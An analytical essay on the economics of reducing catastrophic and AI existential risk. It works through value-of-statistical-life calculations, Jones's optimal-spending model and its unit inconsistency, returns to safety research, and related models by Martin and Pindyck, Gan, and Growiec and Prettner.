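1. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so if one happens, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it.
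2. Lowering the risk of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the DOT's range when they chose their figures, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The government pays at the start, but the benefit might come only at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years divides the value by 1.07¹⁰, or about 1.97, and leaves $646 billion.

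They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes.

Most of these assumptions are deliberately conservative. Replacing the $7 million with the DOT's current $14.2 million would double the result. The 7% discount rate is the higher of two that HHS still uses. The White House budget office replaced its 2003 guidance on such analyses in 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. With a 3% rate, a VSL of $11.8 million and their best guess of a 0.5-percentage-point fall in risk, Shulman and Thornley get benefits of $8.05 trillion, over twenty times the cost. They also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. That share alone is worth $517 billion on the conservative assumptions, so the benefits exceed the cost even if later generations are given no weight.

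The weak part of the argument is the assumption that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, differing in everything we are unsure about, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim feel modest without giving any evidence that the measures work. A better check is to compare the reduction with the total risk. They borrow estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these come to 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The measures would therefore have to remove about a twentieth of the risk per decade, which seems plausible to me for pandemics and much harder to judge for AI.

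### The $10 billion for AI

Very little of the money goes to AI. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to about $320 billion:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Pandemic programmes from the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended to a decade | $176 billion |
| A network that checks US water for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| A stronger Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
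| Nuclear risk | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

Pandemic measures account for about 94% of the total cost and AI research for about 3%, so the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI research achieved nothing. The pandemic measures are worth funding even without counting any catastrophes they might prevent. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the US at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. Pandemics of that size happen about once a century, but there is no comparable record for AI disasters.

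Shulman and Thornley don't test the AI money separately, but their figures are enough to do it. If 0.1 percentage points are worth $646 billion, then $10 billion breaks even when it buys a fall in risk of

0.1 × (10 / 646) ≈ 0.0015 percentage points

The break-even fall in risk is about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century, spread evenly, gives a baseline risk of about 1% for the decade, so the chance of success, q, has to be about 0.15%, or 1 in 700, to break even. With the DOT's current VSL and a 3% discount rate, the break-even fall in risk is only about 1 in 190,000.

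A sceptic can still reject the $10 billion without being extreme. The cautious guesses in the chain of five probabilities put the fall in risk at 5 in a million. That reduction is worth about $3 billion on Shulman and Thornley's harsh assumptions and just under $10 billion with the current VSL and the lower discount rate, so the decision depends on accounting choices unrelated to AI.

### Ceiling prices for the United States

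If AI killed everyone, 330 million Americans would die. Valuing each life at $7 million makes the total value at stake, V, $2,310 trillion. Multiplying V by q and r gives the most the US should pay for a programme, counting only American lives and before any discounting.

| Chance of success (q) | Ceiling if r = 10% | Per American | Ceiling if r = 1% | Per American |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
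| 10% | $23.1 trillion | $70,000 | $2.31 trillion | $7,000 |
| 1% | $2.31 trillion | $7,000 | $231 billion | $700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $23.1 billion | $70 | $2.31 billion | $7 |
| 1 in a million | $231 million | 70 cents | $23.1 million | 7 cents |

Using the Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life would double every figure, and discounting over ten years at 7% would halve it, so the two corrections roughly cancel.

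The claim that a small chance of success is worth trillions holds in only three of the table's eight cells. A one-in-a-million chance of removing a 10% risk is worth $231 million, which would pay for a good research group for many years but not for a national programme. Justifying trillions from American lives alone requires a chance of success of around 1% and a baseline risk of around 10%, or another pair with the same product.

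The amounts per person are easier to judge. Many people would pay $70 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and the EPA's example assumes they would pay $100. It is much less clear that an average family of four would pay $28,000 to lower each member's risk by 1 in 1,000.

### Whether the price holds for large risks

Researchers often measure the value of a statistical life (VSL) using risks of around 1 in 10,000, and the EPA describes its own rules as lowering yearly risks by up to 1 in 1,000. An AI safety programme with a 1% chance of removing a 10% risk lowers that risk by an average of 1 in 1,000, which is at the edge of this range, while a 10% chance of removing it gives an average reduction of 1 in 100, which is far outside the range.

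As Martin and Pindyck explain, the VSL is a local measure, meaning that it gives the rate at which people exchange money for safety in small trades. They write it as

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w)]

Here w is a person's wealth and p is their risk of dying. Their utility is u if they live and v if they die, and v can depend on wealth because heirs inherit it. The symbols u′ and v′ are the utility of one more dollar in each case. The numerator is the utility the person loses by dying, and the denominator is the utility they lose on average by giving up a dollar.

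A large risk affects the VSL in two opposing ways. Paying a lot for safety makes people poorer, so each further dollar matters more to them and the VSL falls. But people who are likely to die have less reason to keep their money, which raises the VSL (economists call this the "dead anyway" effect). In an extinction no heirs survive either, so v′ is zero and the denominator of the VSL formula becomes (1 − p) × u′. A 10% baseline risk then raises the VSL by about a ninth, and a 50% risk doubles it.

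The limit on what people can pay matters more. Martin and Pindyck cite research that estimated the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $8.4 million and the most that people would pay to avoid certain death at $447,000. The second figure is lower because people can't pay more money than they have, not because they value their lives less when death is certain.

Martin and Pindyck also work out how large a cut in everyone's consumption would be as bad as an event that kills a share, d, of the population. If the VSL is seven times lifetime consumption and risk aversion (θ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer) is 2, their formula reduces to

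equivalent cut = 1 − 1 / (1 + 7d)

Simply multiplying by the VSL would give 7d. The two agree for small risks and then separate.

| Share of people killed (d) | Multiplying by the VSL | Martin and Pindyck's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% |
| 100% | 700% | 88% |

For any one person, a 10% risk of death is much like living in a country where a random tenth of the people will die. Simple multiplication is therefore accurate for reductions in risk of a tenth of a percentage point and slightly too high for a full point. For the whole stake it gives an absurd result, because nobody can give up 700% of their consumption.

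In q × r × V, the $2,310 trillion works only as an exchange rate of about $2.3 trillion for each tenth of a percentage point of risk, and only for small changes. It is not what Americans would pay for a guaranteed rescue. It equals about 70 years of US output, and Martin and Pindyck warn that a VSL summed over a whole country can easily exceed 40 years of GDP. The top-left cell of the ceiling-price table, at $70,000 for every adult and child, is therefore too high to take at face value. The cells worth $2.3 trillion or less are safer, since $2.3 trillion is roughly 7% of one year's US output.

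### Several catastrophes at once

The usual rule in cost-benefit analysis is to fund every project whose benefit exceeds its cost. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that this rule can fail when the projects are large.

Suppose that risk aversion is again 2 and that two catastrophes will each halve consumption at some future date unless society prevents them. If only one were coming, society would give up at most 33% of its consumption, both today and at the later date, to prevent it. When both are coming, preventing one of them is worth 40%, because a further loss hurts people more when the other catastrophe has already made them poor. But preventing both is worth only 60%, less than the 80% we would get by adding the two separate values.

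Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project is worth doing by itself, because its benefit of 40% exceeds its cost, but society should carry out only one. Once society has paid for the first, preventing the second is worth a third of the remaining consumption and still costs 35% of it. The same problem can arise with many small projects. If preventing each of a long list of catastrophes is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, the best policy is to prevent only 17 of them.

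None of this matters for a $10 billion programme, which costs about 0.03% of one year's US output. It would matter for a programme costing trillions, because the government would have to compare it with spending on pandemics and nuclear war rather than approve each one separately. Shulman and Thornley avoid the comparison by putting everything into one package with one combined effect. This is a reasonable way to show that the US spends too little overall, but it doesn't show which risk the next billion dollars should go to.

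Martin and Pindyck's 2015 examples also concern catastrophes that make people poorer but don't kill them. A second deadly threat has the opposite effect, lowering the value of protection from AI, as in the earlier example with a 20% risk from other causes.

### Whether extinction is only a sum of deaths

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has used the value of a statistical life (VSL) in a model of how much to spend on AI safety. Lashkari's (2023) slides on that model, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, raise the question of whether human extinction is the same thing as the death of all individuals. Under the VSL, eight billion separate deaths and one extinction have the same cost if each person's risk is the same.

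Most people would say extinction is worse than this method implies. The method leaves out everyone who would have been born later, as well as the loss of languages, science and anything else that outlasts a single life. Martin and Pindyck note that economists disagree on the social value of having more or fewer people. Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations because they think voters would reject the sacrifices needed for a policy that counted them.

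Even for people now alive, the VSL may leave out some of the value of reducing risk. The EPA notes that many studies find people will pay more to reduce a risk if doing so also protects others. Parents may care more about their children's survival than about their own. The manner of death can matter too. The EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, because cancer is usually a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher VSL for deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics for the same reason.

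But the VSL can also overstate the cost of an AI catastrophe, because people may survive it. Lashkari lists catastrophes in which nobody dies, including mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of fulfilment from work. The VSL doesn't measure the cost of these. The median answer of 5% in the AI Impacts survey covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so multiplying it by the value of every life treats all disempowerment as death. If people survive in half of the cases, the VSL applies to only a 2.5% risk, and the other 2.5% needs a separate value, which nobody has measured.

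### Poorer countries

People with less money pay less for safety, so poorer countries have a lower VSL. How much lower depends on the *income elasticity*, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. Kearsley assumes 1, Martin and Pindyck cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.6, and Lashkari gives a range of 0.5 to 1.

If the American VSL is $7 million, a country with as many people as the US but a tenth of the income per person has a VSL of $700,000 with an elasticity of 1, or $2.2 million with an elasticity of 0.5. On Shulman and Thornley's other assumptions, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $65 billion or $204 billion to that country, compared with $646 billion to the US. To break even there, a $10 billion programme has to lower the risk by 1 in 6,500 with the higher elasticity, or 1 in 20,000 with the lower one. A programme that is very good value for the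 US may therefore be a poor use of that country's money.

People in poorer countries have a lower value of a statistical life (VSL) because they have more urgent uses for a dollar, such as food or basic medicine, not because their lives matter less. A worldwide total therefore depends on whether the VSL varies with income. The EPA uses a single VSL for all Americans whatever their income, and extending that practice to eight billion people at $7 million each gives $56,000 trillion. If the VSL instead rises in proportion to income, the worldwide total is about four times the US total, because world output is about four times US output. That gives about $9,200 trillion, a sixth of the first figure. A government deciding how much its own citizens should pay can reasonably use their VSL. For comparing benefits across countries, counting expected lives saved seems better to me than counting dollars.

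Other countries' willingness to pay still matters for large programmes. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth $646 billion to the US, so the US should not fund it alone. But if the VSL rises in proportion to income, the reduction is worth about $2.6 trillion to all countries together, so a group of them could split the cost and each gain more than it paid. Each would gain even more by letting the others pay, since a method that makes AI safe protects every country, including those that paid nothing.

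## From a ceiling price to a budget

At American prices for small risks, a programme with a 1% chance of removing a 10% AI risk is worth up to $2.3 trillion. That ceiling is based on what the whole programme achieves, but the right budget depends on what one more dollar would add, so it might be only $50 billion.

### Average and marginal returns

Suppose a research programme would be worth $1 trillion if it received $50 billion, and its managers fund the best projects first.

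| Spending | Value added | Value added per dollar | Average value per dollar so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First $10 billion | $600 billion | $60 | $60 |
| Second $10 billion | $300 billion | $30 | $45 |
| Third $10 billion | $80 billion | $8 | $33 |
| Fourth $10 billion | $15 billion | $1.50 | $25 |
| Fifth $10 billion | $5 billion | $0.50 | $20 |

The *average return* is the programme's total value divided by its total cost, and the *marginal return* is the value that the next dollar adds. At $50 billion the average return is still $20 per dollar, but the last $10 billion added only $5 billion of value, so the funder should have stopped at $40 billion.

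A funder with better uses for the money should stop sooner. One commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* pointed out that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for roughly $5,000. If a life is worth $10 million, those charities produce $2,000 of value per dollar, far more than even the first $10 billion in the table does. A donor who cares about everyone equally has to take this comparison into account, though a government that spends only on its own citizens can ignore it.

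### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) tries to calculate the right budget for reducing that risk. It starts from Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and cut back their economic activity, which lowered GDP by nearly 4%. Many AI experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so perhaps a similar sacrifice would make sense.

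The value of a statistical life gives a similar answer. At $10 million a life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. This is still a ceiling because it assumes the money would certainly remove the whole risk. To get a budget, Jones needed a model of how much spending would reduce the risk.

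In the model, a typical person has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. An AI catastrophe either happens at the end of a period of T years or never happens. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption during the period, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, and β is a discount factor for the later date. V is the stake, measured here as the utility that the person expects from the rest of their life. At the best level of spending,

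u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Economists call this a first-order condition. The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk from one more dollar spent on safety, multiplied by the value of surviving. If the right side is larger, the person should move another dollar from consumption to safety.

Jones assumed that the risk falls with spending like this:

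δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀, the baseline risk r. With unlimited spending, it falls to (1 − φ)δ₀, so φ is the share of the risk that money can remove. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α measures how quickly their spending lowers the risk. Jones set α by asking what share, ξ, of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on reducing it, which gives αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

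| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| δ₀ | Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that money can remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| V/u′(y) | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| T | Years until the catastrophe happens or doesn't | 10 | 5 to 20 |
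| θ | Risk aversion | 2 | Fixed |
| β | Discount factor | 0.99 for each year | Fixed |
| W_F | Value placed on future generations | 0 | Fixed |

The 180 comes from dividing $10 million by average US consumption, about $56,000 a year. Jones lowers it to 135 in the baseline because a 40-year-old will have ten fewer years to live by the time the risk arrives. Discounting lowers it again to about 120. A risk aversion of 2 means that halving someone's consumption makes each remaining dollar four times as valuable, which makes very large budgets harder to justify.

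Jones doesn't describe the risk function as a search for a breakthrough, but it fits one exactly. Suppose there is a probability φ that a decisive solution exists, and that each extra dollar has the same chance of finding it if it exists and nobody has found it yet. The chance of success after spending x is then

q(x) = φ(1 − e^(−αNx))

and the remaining risk is δ₀ × (1 − q(x)), which is Jones's formula rearranged.

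### The results

In the baseline case, the model gives spending of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. On the breakthrough reading, the chance of success, q, is about one third. The other rows change one assumption at a time, and the last column applies the breakthrough formula to Jones's results.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk | Chance of success (q) |
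| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 33% |
| Half the baseline risk (0.5%) | 8.3% | 0.39% | 22% |
| Twice the baseline risk (2%) | 23.2% | 1.20% | 40% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% | 7% |
| Spending less effective (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% | 7% |
| Spending more effective (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 0.57% | 43% |
| Catastrophe due in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 22% |
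| Catastrophe due in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 38% |

More effective research gets a smaller budget than the baseline, 12.5% against 15.8%, even though it achieves more. Early spending removes most of the removable risk, so further spending adds little. Very ineffective research also gets a small budget, because each dollar spent on it achieves little. A large recommended budget is therefore not a sign that research works well.

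Jones also did 10 million runs, each with the uncertain values drawn at random from the ranges above. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%.

The abstract of the published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), reaches the same main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios even without counting future generations. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) repeated the findings that optimal spending averages just over 8% of GDP and is zero in about a third of runs. He quoted Jones as saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

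### Why 15.8% is too high

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would exceed the model's own ceiling. Jones calculated that removing all the removable risk, which is half a percentage point, is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. The spending would remove only two thirds of that risk, which is worth about 40% of one year's GDP, but it would cost 158%, about four times as much.

The cause is a mismatch of units in the working paper. The risk function treats x as the share of GDP spent in each of ten years, but the model measures the value of life in single years of consumption and compares it with the cost of only one year's spending. Making the two consistent means dividing the value of life by ten, to 18 decades of consumption instead of 180. Jones's introductory arithmetic spreads the cost over the years and gives 5% to 10% of GDP a year as the price of removing the entire 1% risk,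 whereas the model's budget is higher than that for a third of the benefit.

Slides that Jones presented in August 2025 contain a simple check on this. In their baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, but at $10 million a life, a fall of 0.25 percentage points is worth only $25,000 per person, so the spending would not be worthwhile.

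With consistent units, the best budget is zero in every row of the results table, including the baseline. Across the full ranges Jones tried, it is zero in roughly five cases out of six, instead of one in three.

The model can still justify large budgets, but only for larger risks. The baseline risk and the value of life affect the answer only through their product, so multiplying the risk by ten offsets dividing the value of life by ten. Jones's answers for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2% are therefore the correct answers for 5%, 10% and 20%.

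| Baseline risk (r) | Best spending, share of GDP each year for ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Below 2.4% | Nothing |
| 5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 23.2% |

Someone who accepts the 5% median from the AI Impacts survey can still use the model to argue for spending a twelfth of GDP on safety, but with the superforecasters' 0.38%, the model gives a budget of zero. In the August slides, Jones called it straightforward to justify $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP. The model supports that at a 5% risk, where the first dollar buys about two dollars' worth of safety, but not at the 1% Jones assumed, where it buys only 42 cents' worth.

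### When the best budget is zero

Spending should start only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. The best budget is therefore zero when

u′(y) > αN × φδ₀ × βV

Jones writes WTP for the willingness to pay to remove all the removable risk, so WTP = φδ₀βV/u′(y). For small values of ξ, αN is close to ξT. Dividing both sides by u′(y) turns the condition into

ξ × T × WTP < 1

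At the baseline this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the best budget in Jones's model is above zero. If the removable share of the risk were five times smaller, or spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. Once we count the cost of all ten years, T drops out and the condition for a zero budget becomes ξ × WTP < 1. The baseline product is then only 0.3, or 0.42 without the approximation.

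In this model, a small enough chance of success justifies no spending. Suppose the baseline risk is 10% and there is only a 1% chance that a solution exists. With Jones's other values and consistent units, the first dollar buys 8 cents' worth of safety. Spending makes sense only if that chance is above about 12%.

Whether this rules out long shots depends on how much the search costs. Jones assumed that it takes a full year's GDP, about $31 trillion for the United States, to remove half of the removable risk. On that assumption, the first $10 billion lowers the risk by only about 1 in 900,000. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* identified the important question as "how much AI risk reduction you get per dollar". Jones had no data on this and chose a wide range of values instead.

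Research may be far cheaper than that. Keep the 10% risk and the 1% chance that a solution exists, but suppose that $7 billion is enough to find it half the time if it does exist. The ceiling is then the same $2.31 trillion as before, and the first dollar is worth $231 instead of a few cents. The marginal return halves with each further $7 billion and reaches one dollar at

$10 billion × ln(231) ≈ $54 billion

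(The $10 billion is $7 billion divided by ln 2.) So the best budget is $54 billion, or 2.4% of the ceiling. Because the best budget depends on what the chance of success costs as well as how large it is, a small chance can justify a large budget even when a much better but more expensive one would justify no spending.

With this kind of curve, the best budget is never more than about 37% of the ceiling. If the first dollar is worth m dollars, the best budget is ln(m)/m of the ceiling, a share that peaks at 1/e when m is about 2.7. A programme worth at most $1 trillion should therefore receive less than $370 billion, and usually far less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar limit from computer security, where Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects from a breach.

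### How the shape of the curve changes the budget

On Jones's exponential curve, the first dollar is the most productive, and each further dollar returns a constant percentage less than the one before. Nobody has measured whether this is true of safety research.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from ignorance instead. Suppose a problem has a fixed difficulty, D, so that spending D solves it completely and spending any less achieves nothing. If we don't know D even to the nearest factor of ten, we might treat each order of magnitude as equally likely, between a lowest plausible cost, a, and a highest, b. The chance of success after spending z is then

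ln(z/a) / ln(b/a)

and the chance that one more dollar succeeds is 1 / (z × ln(b/a)). Every doubling of total spending adds the same chance of success, and these are called *logarithmic returns*. If the cost could be anywhere from $100 million to $100 trillion, each doubling adds 5 percentage points.

The logarithmic curve falls much more slowly than the exponential one. Here are both, together with a known threshold, for a programme with the same ceiling of $2.31 trillion and a 1% chance that a solution exists.

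| How success depends on spending | Value of the first $1 billion | Value of one more dollar at $100 billion | Best budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, with even odds of finding the solution after $7 billion | $220 billion | 1 cent | $54 billion |
| Logarithmic, from $100 million to $100 trillion | $385 billion | $1.67 | $167 billion |
| Known threshold at $500 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $500 billion |

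A $50 billion programme captures over 99% of the value on the exponential curve, 45% on the logarithmic one, and none with the $500 billion threshold. If the threshold were $3 trillion, it would exceed the ceiling and the best budget would be zero. With a threshold, looking only at the next dollar gives the wrong answer, because each dollar seems useless until the one that reaches the threshold.

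Logarithmic returns are a reasonable starting assumption for a problem that nobody understands well, but we should drop it once we know more. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* lists several exceptions. Some problems have steady returns, such as hauling away rubbish. Others may have no solution, or no one may have a plan of attack, which is the usual reason for not funding teleportation research. A commenter gave the Covid vaccine as an example of a threshold. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have supplied billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. Another commenter quoted a MIRI researcher's summary of MIRI's view of AI risk, "we don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem". If that is right, more money for existing approaches won't help much, but money spent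 looking for new ones might.

Safety research also contains many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argued that a field can have logarithmic returns even if each problem is worth nothing until it is solved. If each order of magnitude of difficulty contains about the same number of problems, and hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, each doubling of total spending solves problems of about the same total value. One of Cotton-Barratt's examples has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. If researchers work on all of them at once, the marginal return after 1,000 units of effort is about a quarter of the return after 200, close to the one-fifth expected under logarithmic returns.

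The argument fails when one discovery is worth much more than all the others. Work on detecting deception, securing models and testing them for dangerous abilities looks like a field with many useful results, so the logarithmic curve probably suits it quite well. Controlling systems much smarter than people may be a single problem on which most of the value depends, and there the curve does little more than reflect that we don't know the cost.

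With logarithmic returns, a programme's value also depends on what everyone else spends. Adding $10 billion to a field that has spent $1 billion raises the chance of success about 25 times as much as adding it to a field that has spent $100 billion. A donor therefore needs to know how much the field has already spent to judge what their gift would achieve.

Jones's model fixes the budget in advance, but a funder can also revise it as results come in. Failure is hard to interpret, though. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort between pursuing known approaches and looking for new ones. When an approach fails, the person can't tell whether it was a bad idea or the whole problem is hard. In the breakthrough reading of Jones's baseline, ten years of failure would lower the probability that a solution exists from 50% to 25%. In the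 example where that probability starts at 1%, failure was almost certain anyway, so the funder learns much less from it about how long to continue.

### The Covid comparison

Lashkari, who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, found the comparison with Covid thought-provoking but loose. Covid killed identifiable people and the cost of the response was fairly clear, while the danger from AI is more speculative and nobody is sure what the money would buy. Lashkari also suggested a comparison with climate change, and put US spending on preventing and limiting it at about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

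Jones had already conceded that the analogy has many limits and that there is little reason to think the 4% spent on Covid was optimal. Comparing 4% of GDP to a 0.3% risk is also misleading, because the 0.3% is based on deaths that happened despite the response, and judging the response requires knowing how many deaths it prevented. At $10 million a life, giving up 4% of a year's GDP is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.034 percentage points, about a ninth of 0.3%. Covid shows that people will make large sacrifices when they feel threatened, but it doesn't help us estimate how well AI safety spending works. The model doesn't use the Covid figures, so its results don't depend on the analogy.

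*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) compares AI with asteroids instead. Both could kill everyone, and a country that prevents either disaster also protects every other country. People who stay at home in a pandemic get much of the benefit themselves, so Covid spending may overstate what countries would pay for protection that everyone shares. Chevalier estimated that $3 billion of US spending on asteroid defence lowered the ten-year risk of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 12 in a million. That saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $750,000 each, which is a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones's method would allow.

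This is good evidence that governments spend little on such risks, but weaker evidence that people value survival at only $750,000. That figure is an average cost, which Chevalier converted into a value of life by assuming constant returns. If returns diminish, the first $3 billion could save lives cheaply while the next billion would cost far more per life. A government that stopped at $3 billion might therefore value lives at well above $750,000. Chevalier also notes that the public may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, and that other countries have an incentive to let the US pay.

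### Doubtful probabilities

Lashkari also questioned the surveys behind the risk estimates. People tend to overstate small probabilities, to be swayed by vivid examples and to answer differently when the wording changes. Lashkari quoted the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who called the AI Impacts survey part of "a well-funded panic campaign". Lashkari also quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, who thought the survey's questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction.

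Jones's baseline risk of 1% seems to allow for this bias, since it is only a fifth of the survey's median answer. But with consistent units, the model recommends spending only when the risk is above 2.4%, so a fivefold bias would change the recommended spending from 8.3% of GDP to nothing. The possible bias therefore matters much more than Jones's results suggest. It matters less if safety research is much cheaper than Jones assumed. In the example with a best budget of $54 billion, assuming a baseline risk of 2% instead of 10% lowers the budget only to $38 billion.

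Lashkari's next objection is that people may dislike acting on a probability they don't trust, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. One way to model it is to consider a range of possible risk functions, find the worst outcome under each budget, and choose the budget whose worst outcome is best. This method can lead to less spending, even though it focuses on the worst outcomes.

Suppose experts agree that a given budget would halve the risk, but disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 10%. A cautious society plans for the worst case, 10%, and spends a lot. Now suppose they agree that the risk is 10%, but disagree about whether spending would halve it or do nothing. In the worst case, the risk stays at 10% whatever society spends, so the same society spends nothing. Planning for the worst case therefore favours a larger budget when the doubt is about the danger and a smaller one when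 it is about the research. AI safety involves plenty of both kinds of doubt, and planning only for the worst case ignores any chance that the research works.

### Separating safety from the pace of AI

Jones treats the arrival of advanced AI as given and asks only how much to spend on making it safe. Lashkari doubted that we can separate AI's safety from its arrival, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans wrote in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI was to slow AI improvement dramatically, and that this wouldn't happen because AI is too valuable.

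Lashkari put AI investment at about 1% of US GDP. A country willing to give up 15.8% of GDP could pay for that investment many times over, so safety research alone probably couldn't use all the money. At that scale, much of the cost would probably be income that people give up because AI arrives later. The amount depends on how fast AI would otherwise raise incomes, and Jones's model doesn't count this lost income as a cost of safety.

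But Gans goes too far in treating a slowdown as the only option. Kutasov and colleagues showed that training methods have already reduced some kinds of misbehaviour in current models, although nobody knows whether such methods will work on much more capable ones. A newer paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), describes more precisely when safety and speed conflict. It models an AI company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and it takes the company 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts.

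Taking the extra computing power for safety from customers doesn't slow AI progress. Taking it from capability research does, which gives safety researchers more time but delays better services. Gan capped customers' losses at about two months' worth of the services they would normally receive during the 18 months. Within that limit, taking the computing power from customers and using more of it early lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability less than one percentage point further.

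Gan's percentages depend on an assumed link between safety research and risk, so they aren't evidence that the research works. They show that a company could greatly expand safety research without slowing AI if its customers bear the cost. Slowing down becomes the cheaper choice when capability research uses more than about 64% of the computing power. Gan notes that in one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Safety research also can't be separated from the pace of AI if it makes AI more capable.

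## What a guaranteed good outcome is worth if AI makes everyone rich

The value of a statistical life measures what survival is worth in today's world. But an AI that could kill everyone might also make everyone much richer if researchers made it safe. In a catastrophe, people would then lose that extra wealth as well as their lives, so the stake, V, would be larger. The size of the increase depends on how much people who already have plenty value extra money, which risk aversion (θ) measures.

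*The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture from the Australian Treasury, compares such a technology to a bridge that halves travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing under everyone on it. A government could ask how much risk would justify closing the bridge, or how much it should pay to strengthen it. Economists have modelled both questions for AI, and the answers are easy to confuse. Strengthening the bridge can be worth a lot even if people would accept a large risk to use it, because it is worth paying more to keep a more useful bridge standing.

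### The formula for the payment

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) asked what share of its consumption society would give up every year, forever, to replace a risky AI future with a guaranteed good one. They assume that machines will do all economically valuable work and make the big decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back growth. Consumption can then grow about as fast as computing hardware has accumulated, at 20% to 30% a year instead of 1.75%. This growth continues indefinitely if the AI's goals match human interests and people can still correct any mistakes they made in setting them. If the goals are wrong from the start, everyone dies at once.

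When θ = 1, the utility of consuming C is its natural logarithm, ln C, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Suppose consumption starts at C0 and grows at rate g, and society discounts future utility at rate ρ. The total utility of the good future is

W = (ln C0 + g/ρ) / ρ

The dead have zero utility, so an immediate extinction risk of p lowers expected utility by p × W. Giving up a share, s, of consumption costs −ln(1 − s) of utility each year, or −ln(1 − s)/ρ in total. Setting the two losses equal gives the largest payment worth making:

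s = 1 − e^(−p(ln C0 + g/ρ))

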